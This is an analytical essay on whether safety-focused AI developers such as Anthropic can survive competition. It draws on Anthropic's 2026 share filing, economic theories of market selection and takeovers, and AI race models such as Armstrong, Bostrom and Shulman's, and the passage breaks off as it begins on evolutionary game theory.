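# Can safety-focused and mission-driven AI developers survive competition? The argument and the evidence

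## The argument, its two versions and the people who make it

A safety-focused AI developer says that safety is a main reason it exists and that it will make sacrifices for it. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is the best-known example. Its founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take the dangers of the technology seriously enough. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had itself begun in 2015 as a nonprofit with a public mission.

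Many people, including some inside these companies, argue that safety-focused and mission-driven AI developers cannot last because money, computing power and skilled staff go to whoever grows fastest. On this view, a company that holds back on principle must either fall behind or stop holding back. OpenAI's founders made a version of this argument in emails to one another in 2017 and 2018. Two events in 2026 point in different directions. In February, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development under certain conditions, which looks like abandoning a principle under pressure. In October, it filed to list its shares on the stock market, which suggests that competition had not destroyed it.

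### The companies and their vocabulary

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that until recently only three to five companies could do this, all of them American, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just joined them. There are so few because training these models is expensive. Models improve predictably when developers train them with more computation and data. Amodei and his colleagues first measured that trend on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that it would still hold at $10 billion.

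A mission-driven organisation has founding documents that put some public purpose beside or above profit. One legal form is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public, states the company's benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, but they largely decide how much weight each interest gets.

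A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it applies if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The company writes the policy itself and can change it. Amodei explained the policy at the Council on Foreign Relations by comparing it to the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs. At the level above the one Anthropic's models had reached at the time, a model could help an unskilled person do things with biological or chemical weapons that otherwise take something like a doctorate in virology. A model at that level needs training and filters to stop it from giving such help, and security to stop thieves from copying it.

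### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Frontier AI needs ever more capital, computing power and scarce staff.
2. Investors, suppliers and researchers give these to the developer that grows fastest.
3. Putting safety or a public mission first slows a developer's growth.
4. Therefore a developer that puts them first loses its place at the frontier, or keeps its place by dropping its principles.

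Anthropic's accounts support the first premise, though so far the company has needed capital more to convince suppliers that it can meet very large commitments than to cover losses. It agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceX's AI business by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion, of which it still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

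Those promises also illustrate the second premise. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei explained that a developer must reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them, based on a guess about future revenue. Anthropic had started the year with run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $10 billion, which had been growing tenfold annually. If that growth continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if the company bought $1 trillion a year of computing power on that assumption and its revenue was only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

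This complicates the premise. Computing power does go to developers with fast expected growth, but a developer that expects too much growth can fail, so competition can remove reckless developers as well as scrupulous ones. Amodei's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that matching a rival's trillion-dollar purchase must be worth something. Amodei agreed that there would be some gain but said the rival might go bankrupt first. He has an obvious interest in describing his own spending as prudent, but the arithmetic is correct regardless of who does it.

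The third premise is the most open to dispute, because "safety" covers measures that burden a developer to very different degrees. Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that this "had real commercial consequences". He also said that the company paid for years of research into the inner workings of its models without a commercial return. The burden looks lighter when measured in computing power. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises the writer Scott Alexander as estimating that regulation adds at most 1–2% to training costs.

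None of these figures measures everything a developer gives up in revenue, speed or computing power to make its systems or conduct safer. But they suggest that delay is the biggest sacrifice. A company can set aside a few per cent of its computers and still release on schedule, whereas six months is a long time in a market where one leading developer or another releases a new model every couple of months. If competition weakens developers' principles, one would expect them to drop promises to wait before promises to do research. The commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was a promise to wait.

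The argument also assumes, though its supporters often don't say so, that small disadvantages compound. Otherwise a developer that grows a little more slowly might hold a comfortable third place for decades, as firms do in many industries. Supporters usually expect compounding because AI helps to build better AI. Amodei estimated on the podcast that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall work by 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, and compared the effect to a snowball. Patel was unconvinced, since the leading companies kept swapping places every few months and none had pulled away. By October, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to get its AI working on the next generation of AI.

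### Elimination and convergence

The conclusion in step 4 joins two claims with an "or", and they need separate treatment.

The **elimination claim** is that competition drives developers with goals other than growth out of business or away from the frontier. Amodei has said that if Anthropic sits on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as ..." (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

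The **convergence claim** is that safety-focused and mission-driven developers survive only by coming to behave like their rivals. In *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, a July 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hermle argues that a safety-motivated developer has "no choice but to act as if it were an uncompromising profit-maximizing entity", because otherwise its suppliers of computing power will take their business elsewhere.

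Someone who holds both claims can explain any outcome. If a principled developer fails, they can say competition eliminated it, and if it thrives, they can say it must have converged, or it would have failed. If it employs hundreds of safety researchers, they can call this cheap publicity. If it turns down a lucrative contract, they can say the contract was too small to matter or the company will give in later. Nothing a surviving company could do would count against the argument. A better test would look for convergence in the company's conduct, using a standard fixed beforehand, instead of inferring it from survival.

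The developer's own earlier promises are a better standard than resemblance to rivals. Two companies can grow alike because the careful one loosens its rules or because the careless one tightens them, and only the loosening fits the convergence claim. Keeping the promises must also require some sacrifice, since a company that keeps an easy promise hasn't shown how it acts under pressure.

Anthropic's reasoning makes this harder to judge than it would be for a firm that had promised not to pollute. The company holds that making AI safer requires building more powerful AI, which The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes as the central paradox of Anthropic's share offering. If that is right, growth serves the mission, so the company's growth doesn't show which of the two it cares about more. An observer can learn that only from cases where the two conflict and the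 company has to choose.

### Four tests

Four observable outcomes can stand in for the two claims.

| Test | Claim it bears on | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of independence | Elimination | The developer closes, or another company buys or absorbs it | It remains a separate company under its own management |
| Loss of frontier position | Elimination | Its best models fall well behind the leaders' and stay there | Its models remain at or near the top over several years |
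| Withdrawal of costly commitments | Convergence | It drops or weakens a public promise when keeping it would cost revenue or time | It keeps such a promise and pays the price |
| Transfer of control to investors | Convergence | Investors gain the power to choose most of the board | People chosen for the mission keep that power |

These results don't always occur together. A takeover, for example, ends a developer's independence but may well strengthen its position at the frontier if the buyer is rich. The circumstances of a withdrawn promise also matter, because companies sometimes drop a rule after learning that it was a bad one. It is more suspicious when a company drops a rule just as it starts to constrain what the company does, and puts nothing similarly demanding in its place.

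The fourth test can only partly settle who controls Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the remaining board seats. Anthropic set out both arrangements on the first pages of its filing. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complained that public shareholders will have "zero voice in how the company is run". That is a fair complaint about shareholder rights, but it is also evidence against the convergence claim, since investors have not taken control on paper.

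Formal control may not be the right thing to examine, however. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which limits its independence. Hermle argues that investors and suppliers have leverage even without votes, because they can withhold what the developer needs. Google competes with Anthropic, owns non-voting shares in it and is due $111 billion from it for cloud computing, much of which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the machines. Even a board that owes nothing to investors has to find that money. Passing the control test therefore rules out convergence through formal control but not through commercial pressure, so the test on costly commitments has to count for more.

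### Those who think the pressure decisive

Hermle argues that frontier AI is so expensive that only large technology companies and a few very large investors can pay for it, and that they will not stake billions on a developer that might refuse to release the result for altruistic reasons. In this view, special corporate structures and safety frameworks survive only because they have not yet interfered with profit. Hermle still accepts that safe, reliable AI is often the best product to sell, and thinks technical safety research inside the companies is worthwhile. Hermle's doubts are about cases where safety and profit conflict, and above all about what companies do about regulation.

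Accounts from inside the industry support part of this argument. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), Mrinank Sharma, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that staff there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Amodei said on the podcast that the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values was "just incredible", and that Anthropic made things harder for itself with "all this safety stuff we do".

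In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks for government help in coordinating a slowdown. It says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that may follow once AI automates AI research. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so people who make the decisions hold this view, as well as junior staff.

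The sentence is strong evidence that the pressure exists, but weaker evidence that nobody could resist it, because the belief that no company can slow down alone is convenient for anyone who runs one and doesn't want to slow down. The sentence is also narrower than the convergence claim. A developer might be unable to slow down by itself but still able to test its models more carefully than its rivals do, or to turn away some customers.

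### Those who think safety can win business

Amodei's answer is the "race to the top", in which one developer's higher standard wins it staff, customers or political support, and rivals copy that standard. In a race to the bottom, by contrast, each competitor lowers its standards because others have or might. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says Anthropic aimed from the start to make safety "something on which AI companies compete".

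This challenges the third premise, and it works in more than one way. The simplest is through customers. Amodei argued in an interview, summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), that businesses want models they can control and understand, so the work that makes a model safe also sells it. It also works through rivals' staff. People at other companies already wanted safety frameworks, and Amodei said Anthropic's policy "gave those people permission" to argue for them, as The Decoder reported. If standards spread like this, the careful developer's disadvantage shrinks because its competitors take on the same burdens.

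Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies had all followed Anthropic's policy with their own within a few months, but Meta took about seventeen months, until February 2025. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind may resemble Anthropic's because large companies under similar regulatory pressure arrived at similar documents. Dubach adds that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic once it competes with them seriously for revenue. The race to the top also can't be tested if every rival's safety policy counts as evidence of Anthropic's influence. The customer channel covers only the kinds of safety that customers notice. A bank will pay for a model that follows instructions, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon.

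### Those who think only binding rules or coordination will do

People in this camp mostly accept the first three premises but deny that the conclusion is inevitable. A safety measure slows a developer relative to its rivals only if the rivals can skip it. If every developer has to adopt the measure, it may still slow them all down, but it no longer puts any of them at a disadvantage.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* makes the standard comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said in a comment on the employee statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and concluded that survival depends on coordination.

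Amodei now belongs partly in this camp. His September 2026 essay proposes three steps. The first, which Anthropic committed to immediately, is to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's so they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The second is to limit the pace of progress, which requires agreement among companies in democratic countries and, for some forms of coordination, government support because of legal obstacles. The third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic would give up some privacy and spend some effort on its own, but it would slow down only by agreement with others. Mowshowitz found the same position in the share filing, that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development by itself.

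Hermle also wants binding rules but does not want the companies closely involved in writing them. Hermle argues that a developer under commercial pressure will favour rules that it can evade or that burden its competitors, so legislators who start from the companies' own safety frameworks have already conceded too much. Under Amodei's plan, the companies would help set the common standards. Whether that is wise depends a good deal on the convergence claim, because a developer that has come to behave like its rivals is a poor adviser on how to restrain them.

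## Economic theory: when markets remove firms that pursue other goals

The elimination claim applies an old economic idea to AI, namely that competition selects among firms much as nature selects among animals. Economists first used this idea to defend the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. Critics had objected that real managers don't make the calculations this would require. Economists replied that managers' intentions don't matter, because the firms that survive are the ones that happened to act profitably. On this view, a firm can follow its founder's principles only as long as it can afford to. The theories disagree about how much profit a firm can give up and still survive.

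### Selection by profit

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Anyone who knew where the petrol was could predict which road would still carry traffic later, even though no traveller had planned a route. Profit plays the part of petrol for firms, and a firm that keeps making losses eventually closes.

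Alchian's argument is weaker than the versions people now repeat. In his account, firms can survive without maximizing profit or matching a perfect competitor, as long as they make some profit and beat the competitors they actually have. A developer that gives up a tenth of its revenue for safety survives as long as the rest covers its costs. It gets into trouble only if rivals push prices down, or the cost of competing up, until it can no longer make a profit.

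Milton Friedman went further in a 1953 essay, arguing that firms behave as if they were maximising their expected returns, because those that do gain resources and expand while others shrink. He allowed one exception, which Dutta and Radner (1999) quote in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*: a losing firm can continue "only by the addition of resources from outside". That exception matters in AI, where Anthropic's survival has depended on investors' willingness to fund it at least as much as on its profits.

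Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in a dissertation he finished in 1964. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that simple models of an evolving industry showed that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions his essay hadn't mentioned. For example, profitable firms must expand. Even the most profitable firm takes no customers from its rivals if it pays all its profit to its owners. Firms must also keep the policies that make them profitable, since a firm that finds the right policy by luck may drop it the next year. And competition must be strong enough to hurt less profitable firms.

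Winter and Richard Nelson later built a model in which Friedman is right. According to Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), this result requires that firms pay for growth out of their own earnings, prices stay fixed and every firm has the same technology. The most profitable firms then grow fastest and eventually dominate. The result weakened when Blume and Easley let prices change, because the growth of one type of firm changes prices and so changes which type is most profitable. Inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones. AI developers don't fit the simple case well, since they raise much of their capital from outside and sell different models at changing prices.

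In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm that maximises profit eventually goes bankrupt. The firm's earnings fluctuate, and its manager decides how much to pay the owners and how much to keep in reserve. Returns diminish as the firm grows, so beyond some point an extra dollar is worth more to the owners if it is paid out than if the firm keeps it. A profit maximiser pays out everything above that point, which caps its reserve, and a run of bad years eventually exhausts it. A firm that pays out less than it earns on average keeps adding to its reserve and has some chance of surviving forever.

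As a hypothetical example, if the capped reserve leaves a 2% risk of ruin every year, the profit maximiser has a 13% chance of lasting a century, and that chance keeps falling afterwards. If the other firm starts with the same risk but its growing reserve halves the risk each year, its chance of never failing is about 96%.

Two of the model's conditions limit how far this result applies to AI. Investors must accept less than the best return the firm could generate, because otherwise they would fund only profit maximisers. That seems possible while a few developers have opportunities that nobody else can offer. Dutta and Radner also assume that returns diminish with size, whereas supporters of the elimination claim usually believe that a lead in AI makes it easier to gain a bigger one. The model's long-lived firms depart from profit maximisation by hoarding cash, which protects them in a way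 that spending the surplus on safety research would not.

Investors do some of the selecting when they decide which firms to fund. Blume and Easley point out that if investors had accurate expectations and could trade on every possible outcome, they would never fund a firm that didn't maximise profit. If some investors are mistaken, they may fund such a firm, and its survival then depends on how long those investors' money lasts. Both cases assume that investors want only money, so they don't cover an investor who knowingly accepts a lower return because they think a careful developer should exist.

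Alchian also warned against reading too much into survival. In his example, two million people pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing by chance alone. Perhaps half a dozen developers have worked at the frontier of AI, over a few years, so the survival or failure of any one of them is weak evidence about the effect of its principles.

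### Takeovers and amoral drift

A firm that is bought can stay in business but lose its principles. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) show how this can happen even when most of the firm's shareholders approve of those principles.

Suppose a company has 100 shares and its managers can run it clean or dirty. If they run it clean, it makes $100 and harms nobody. If they run it dirty, it makes $150 but causes $60 of pollution damage to other people. Running it clean is better for society, because the dirty profit is worth only $90 after subtracting the harm. Hart and Zingales assume each shareholder gives harm to others a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means counting it in full. A shareholder votes for clean if $100 is more than $150 minus the weighted harm, which requires a weight above 5/6. Suppose all the shareholders meet this demanding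 standard.

Now a bidder who cares only about money offers $1.20 for every share, whether or not enough people accept, and says it will force out the remaining shareholders at $1.10 if it wins a majority. Someone with one share does better by selling whether the bid succeeds or fails. If it fails, they can buy the share back for $1.00 and keep the difference. If it succeeds, they get $1.20 instead of $1.10. One share in a hundred is also very unlikely to decide the outcome, so its owner feels little responsibility for the result. Everyone therefore sells, and the bidder pays $120 for a company that will make $150 operating dirty, even though every shareholder would have voted against the change.

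Nobody has a matching reason to clean up a dirty company, because a well-meaning buyer would have to pay $150 for a business that would then make $100. Hart and Zingales call the resulting one-way movement from clean to dirty "amoral drift". The drift depends on people caring about harm only when they feel responsible for it. In support, they cite an experiment in which 10–25% of households didn't answer the door after being warned that a fund-raiser might call.

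Hart and Zingales say that such an unrestricted takeover market no longer exists in the United States. Courts in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, have made it hard for a bidder to pay shareholders who hold out much less than those who sell first. Companies have also adopted "poison pills", which make a hostile purchase so expensive that the bidder in effect has to win a shareholder vote. In a vote, shareholders who care about harm can act on that concern. Hart and Zingales observe in *The New Corporate Governance* (2022) that shareholders now sometimes press companies to do things that may lower their market value. The remaining drift comes largely from directors and fund managers who believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

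Amoral drift can therefore happen only if a company has scattered owners who can sell control one share at a time. Anthropic doesn't meet that condition, because its founders' special share and its trust keep public shareholders from having control. A smaller developer with ordinary shares and no such protection might meet it.

### Growing alike without a change of owner

Firms can also come to resemble one another while their owners stay the same. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell accepted market competition as one cause of this similarity and looked for others. They used the term "institutional isomorphism" for organisations in the same field becoming alike for reasons that may have nothing to do with efficiency.

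Coercive pressure comes from governments, public expectations and other organisations that a firm depends on. Of DiMaggio and Powell's mechanisms, it is the closest to the market pressure in the convergence claim. Hermle describes this kind of pressure in arguing that suppliers of computing power can make a principled developer behave like any other. But a law that makes every developer test its models is also coercive pressure.

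Mimetic pressure leads a firm to imitate whoever looks successful when nobody knows what works. Alchian expected this too, and noted that imitation spares managers from making decisions that would be inexcusable if they went wrong. A developer might copy a rival's release schedule for that reason, even though a slower one would have done it no harm.

Professions create normative pressure because people with the same training and contacts carry the same ideas of good practice from employer to employer. In AI, this could spread caution as easily as haste. Amodei's account of staff at other companies arguing for safety frameworks is an example of it spreading caution.

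The conditions for all of these pressures exist in frontier AI, which has few suppliers, great uncertainty and a small pool of researchers who move between companies. So we should expect developers to resemble one another whether or not firms lose out by pursuing other goals. This is another reason to judge convergence by comparing a developer with its own earlier promises rather than with other developers.

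### What could pay for a principle

If a firm can survive as long as its revenue covers its costs, a principled firm can last by finding an advantage that offsets the added costs of its principles, and economists have proposed several such advantages.

Henry Hansmann, in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), considered buyers who can't judge what they are getting. For example, someone who pays a charity to feed strangers overseas will never see the meals. A business could keep the money, but a nonprofit is not allowed to distribute its profits to the people who control it, so they have less to gain by cheating. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer formalized this argument in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). In their model, the head of a nonprofit can still enjoy a surplus as perks, such as a nicer office, but perks are worth less than cash.

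Suppose an entrepreneur could save $10 by skimping on quality after the sale, but would find the guilt and trouble as bad as losing $7. In a for-profit firm, the entrepreneur can pocket the $10 and will skimp. In a nonprofit, the money can only go on perks worth 60 cents on the dollar, so the gain is $6 and the entrepreneur won't skimp. Customers foresee this and pay more to the nonprofit. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that even a selfish entrepreneur may choose nonprofit status, because it makes the promise of quality believable.

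Part of Hansmann's argument applies to AI. A business that buys access to a model can't check how it will behave in every unusual situation, so it should value a developer it can trust. But a public benefit corporation may pay profits to its shareholders, and a developer's founders and staff can become very rich if its shares rise. The legal form changes what directors must consider but leaves the financial reward for cutting corners, so it gives buyers weaker assurance than Hansmann's nonprofit does.

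Firms also profit from trust only when the benefits reach the buyer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt other people. Customers will pay for their own safety, which gives a firm some reason to protect them, though less when they can't see how safe the product is. When accidents hurt other people, the firm's incentive to prevent them depends much more on legal liability. Trout's review of the theory also finds that competition can discourage safety research that firms must pay for in advance, because each firm has fewer sales over which to spread the cost and rivals may use the findings for free. Much AI safety research is of this kind.

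Mission can lower costs as well as raise revenue. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modelled employees who work hard without large bonuses if they share their employer's mission. Competition for staff helps by matching people with missions they believe in. But staff who joined for one mission resist changing it, even when change would be sensible.

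For a safety-focused developer, that resistance is partly an advantage. If staff accept lower pay because of the mission, a company that abandons the mission loses that discount, so convergence raises its wage costs. The theory holds only if enough highly skilled people share the mission, and the pay discounts measured in other industries vary widely. Payroll must also be a large part of costs, which is doubtful for companies that spend most of their money on computing power.

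Protected voting control supplies no money, but it stops takeovers. Hart and Zingales discuss founders who keep most of the votes while selling most of the shares, and founders who leave a large block of shares to a foundation, as at the brewer Carlsberg. These arrangements also protect bad managers, which is why Hart and Zingales think entrenched boards suit charities better than companies. They doubt that benefit corporations will achieve much through the courts, because shareholders already find it hard to sue a board for neglecting profit, and neglect of a mission is even harder to prove.

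Managers who control a firm can spend money on principle only if the firm earns more than it needs to survive, which is possible when it has few competitors. Blume and Easley quote an early statement of this point by Stephen Enke. He expected that where firms compete actively, only those with close to the best possible policy would survive, but that this would not hold where each firm has its own monopoly. There are few frontier developers, which should leave them some surplus. But they compete hard and spend much of what they earn on the next model.

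Hart and Zingales argue that stronger competition can reduce the profit shareholders give up by avoiding harm. Suppose a factory can make 100 units at $8 each with dirty production, which causes $300 of damage in total, or at $10 each with clean production. At a price of $12, choosing clean production means giving up $200 of profit, so shareholders vote for it if they give the damage a weight above 2/3. If competition lowers the price to $9, dirty production earns only $100 and clean production loses money. Avoiding the damage then means closing the factory, which costs shareholders $100, so they vote to close it if they give the damage a weight above 1/3. This does not weaken the claim that competition eliminates such firms, because the owners avoid the damage by leaving the market.

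But if one dirty rival is ready to serve all the customers, the clean firm loses its sales and the damage happens anyway, and may even be larger. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway. Anthropic's case for building frontier models relies on a similar judgement, that having a careful developer at the frontier is better than having none there.

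### How a small gap in growth becomes fatal

None of these theories quantifies the offsetting advantage a firm needs. In a simple example, two firms start with equal revenue. One multiplies it by 3.0 every year and the other, which is more careful, by 2.8. After five years the slower firm is 71% as large as the faster one, because (2.8 ÷ 3.0)⁵ is 0.71. But its revenue is 172 times what it was at the start, so competition has not eliminated it.

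Now suppose that a firm must train a model each year to stay at the frontier, that the training cost triples annually, and that both firms start with revenue 20% above that cost. The table sets the first year's training cost at 100 and ignores all other costs.

| Year | Faster firm's revenue | Slower firm's revenue | Cost of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| 1 | 360 | 336 | 300 |
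| 2 | 1,080 | 941 | 900 |
| 3 | 3,240 | 2,634 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 9,720 | 7,376 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 29,160 | 20,652 | 24,300 |

The slower firm can't pay for the third year's model, even though its revenue is 22 times what it was at the start. If it had saved every earlier surplus, it would have 97, enough to cover the third year's shortfall of 66 but not the fourth year's 724. Investors could fill the gap, but they would have to put in the equivalent of about 2.5% of the firm's revenue in the third year, 10% in the fourth and 18% in the fifth.

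The slower firm fails because the cost of training a frontier model grows faster than its revenue, not because its rival grows faster. If that cost multiplied by 2.8 a year, the firm would keep its 20% margin indefinitely, even as its rival pulled further ahead. The elimination claim therefore depends on training costs growing as fast as the fastest firm's revenue. They plausibly would if the leaders define the frontier by spending whatever they can afford. The example fails if cheaper training methods let a firm match the leaders for less. It also assumes that the careful firm is the slower one, but at the start of 2026 Anthropic was growing much faster than either firm in the example.

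To match the faster firm's growth, the slower firm needs to multiply its revenue by a further 3.0 ÷ 2.8 every year, an extra 7.1%. Customers' trust or cheaper staff may provide that extra growth, depending on what caused the gap.

Suppose the careful firm grows more slowly because it diverts one-fifteenth of its budget, or 6.7%, to safety, and growth is proportional to what a firm spends on it. If customers trust the firm enough to pay 7.1% more, the extra revenue restores its growth spending every year and closes the gap permanently. To do the same, a wage discount must save 6.7% of total spending. Staff would have to accept 27% less than they could earn elsewhere if they account for a quarter of the budget, or 67% less if they account for a tenth, which few people would accept. Because the industry spends so heavily on computing power, customer trust is more promising than a wage discount.

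One-fifteenth is close to Anthropic's reported 6% of research computing, but that figure leaves out other costs, and some of the work probably improved the products.

A fixed premium isn't enough if the careful firm's disadvantage comes from delay. If the firm loses customers each year because it releases later, and extra money can't buy back the time, the premium must keep rising for the firm to stay level with its rival, from 7% in the first year to 15% in the second and 41% in the fifth. A fixed premium of 10% only postpones its exit from the third year to the fifth. A developer can plausibly fund safety research from customers' goodwill for a long time, but it can't offset repeated delays that way.

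### Firms close to failure

The slower firm probably changes its conduct before it drops out. In its second year it has 941 to spend on a model that costs 900, so any precaution that costs more than 41 would force it to drop out.

A firm in that position also has less to lose from a disaster. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it might do. Imagine a company worth $1 billion with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. A precaution that halves that chance is worth $50 million to society but only $500,000 to the company, which can't lose more than it has. If the precaution costs $10 million, the company won't take it unless the law or its own principles require it to.

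Financial trouble can make this worse. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners also value the profits their firm would make if it survived. If an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy, the firm may take more care than is efficient. If low profits are the more likely cause, it takes less care than judgment-proofness alone would predict, because spending on precautions brings bankruptcy closer and the firm may fail before any accident happens. Studies that Trout cites found that companies with thin operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. That fits the model, though a shortage of cash would also explain it.

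These incentives are weakest for rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, which are also the harms that safety-focused AI developers say they exist to prevent. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, suggests compulsory insurance as a partial remedy, because premiums turn a distant and uncertain loss into a yearly bill. For this to work, the insurer has to be able to see how careful the developer is and charge accordingly. The law would have to require the insurance, since a firm that can't pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one.

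## Models of an AI race, and experiments on how competition changes conduct

The economic theories above are about whether a firm can afford its principles, and they mostly leave out how developers watch and respond to one another. Game theorists have modelled these responses in AI development since at least 2013. In their models, each developer decides how much safety to give up for speed based on what it expects its rivals to do. The results are therefore relevant mainly to the convergence claim. The models seldom predict who survives, and in most of them every competitor remains at the end unless a catastrophe ruins them all.

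### One prize and one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a simple model that later papers often start from. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

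The larger the maximum μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, a weak team can't win by cutting corners, but if μ is small, cutting corners decides most races. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

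Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 know neither their own capability nor their rival's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its level by 0.01 wins about one percentage point more often. Each extra win is worth 0.8, so it gains 0.008. But its AI is also one percentage point more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The cut is a net gain, and the rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss from a further cut are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is μ ÷ (e × n), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

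The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team still wins half the time, as it would have if neither had cut back on safety.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to other cases, keeping μ at 1. It gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
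| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by cutting safety. Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer because winning matters less. More surprisingly, the race is also safer when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its own safety to stay ahead.

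More teams usually raise the risk of disaster, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The elimination claim depends on what happens to a team that refuses to cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues don't work this out, but their set-up allows it. In the two-team example with no information, suppose one team binds itself to full safety and its rival knows this. The rival's best safety level is then about 0.82 instead of 0.5, because it already wins most of the time and further cuts would mainly raise the risk of disaster when it wins. The careful team wins a third of the races instead of half, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The careful team does better than it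 would by racing, since it ends up with a working AI 33% of the time rather than 25%.

This depends on the rival believing the promise, since the careful team would gain by secretly breaking it. It also depends on there being only one race. Actual developers compete over one model after another, so none has yet faced a single decision that settled the whole competition.

### Copying whoever does better

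*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategy is earning more instead of calculating the best one. This copying is close to the mimetic pressure DiMaggio and Powell described.

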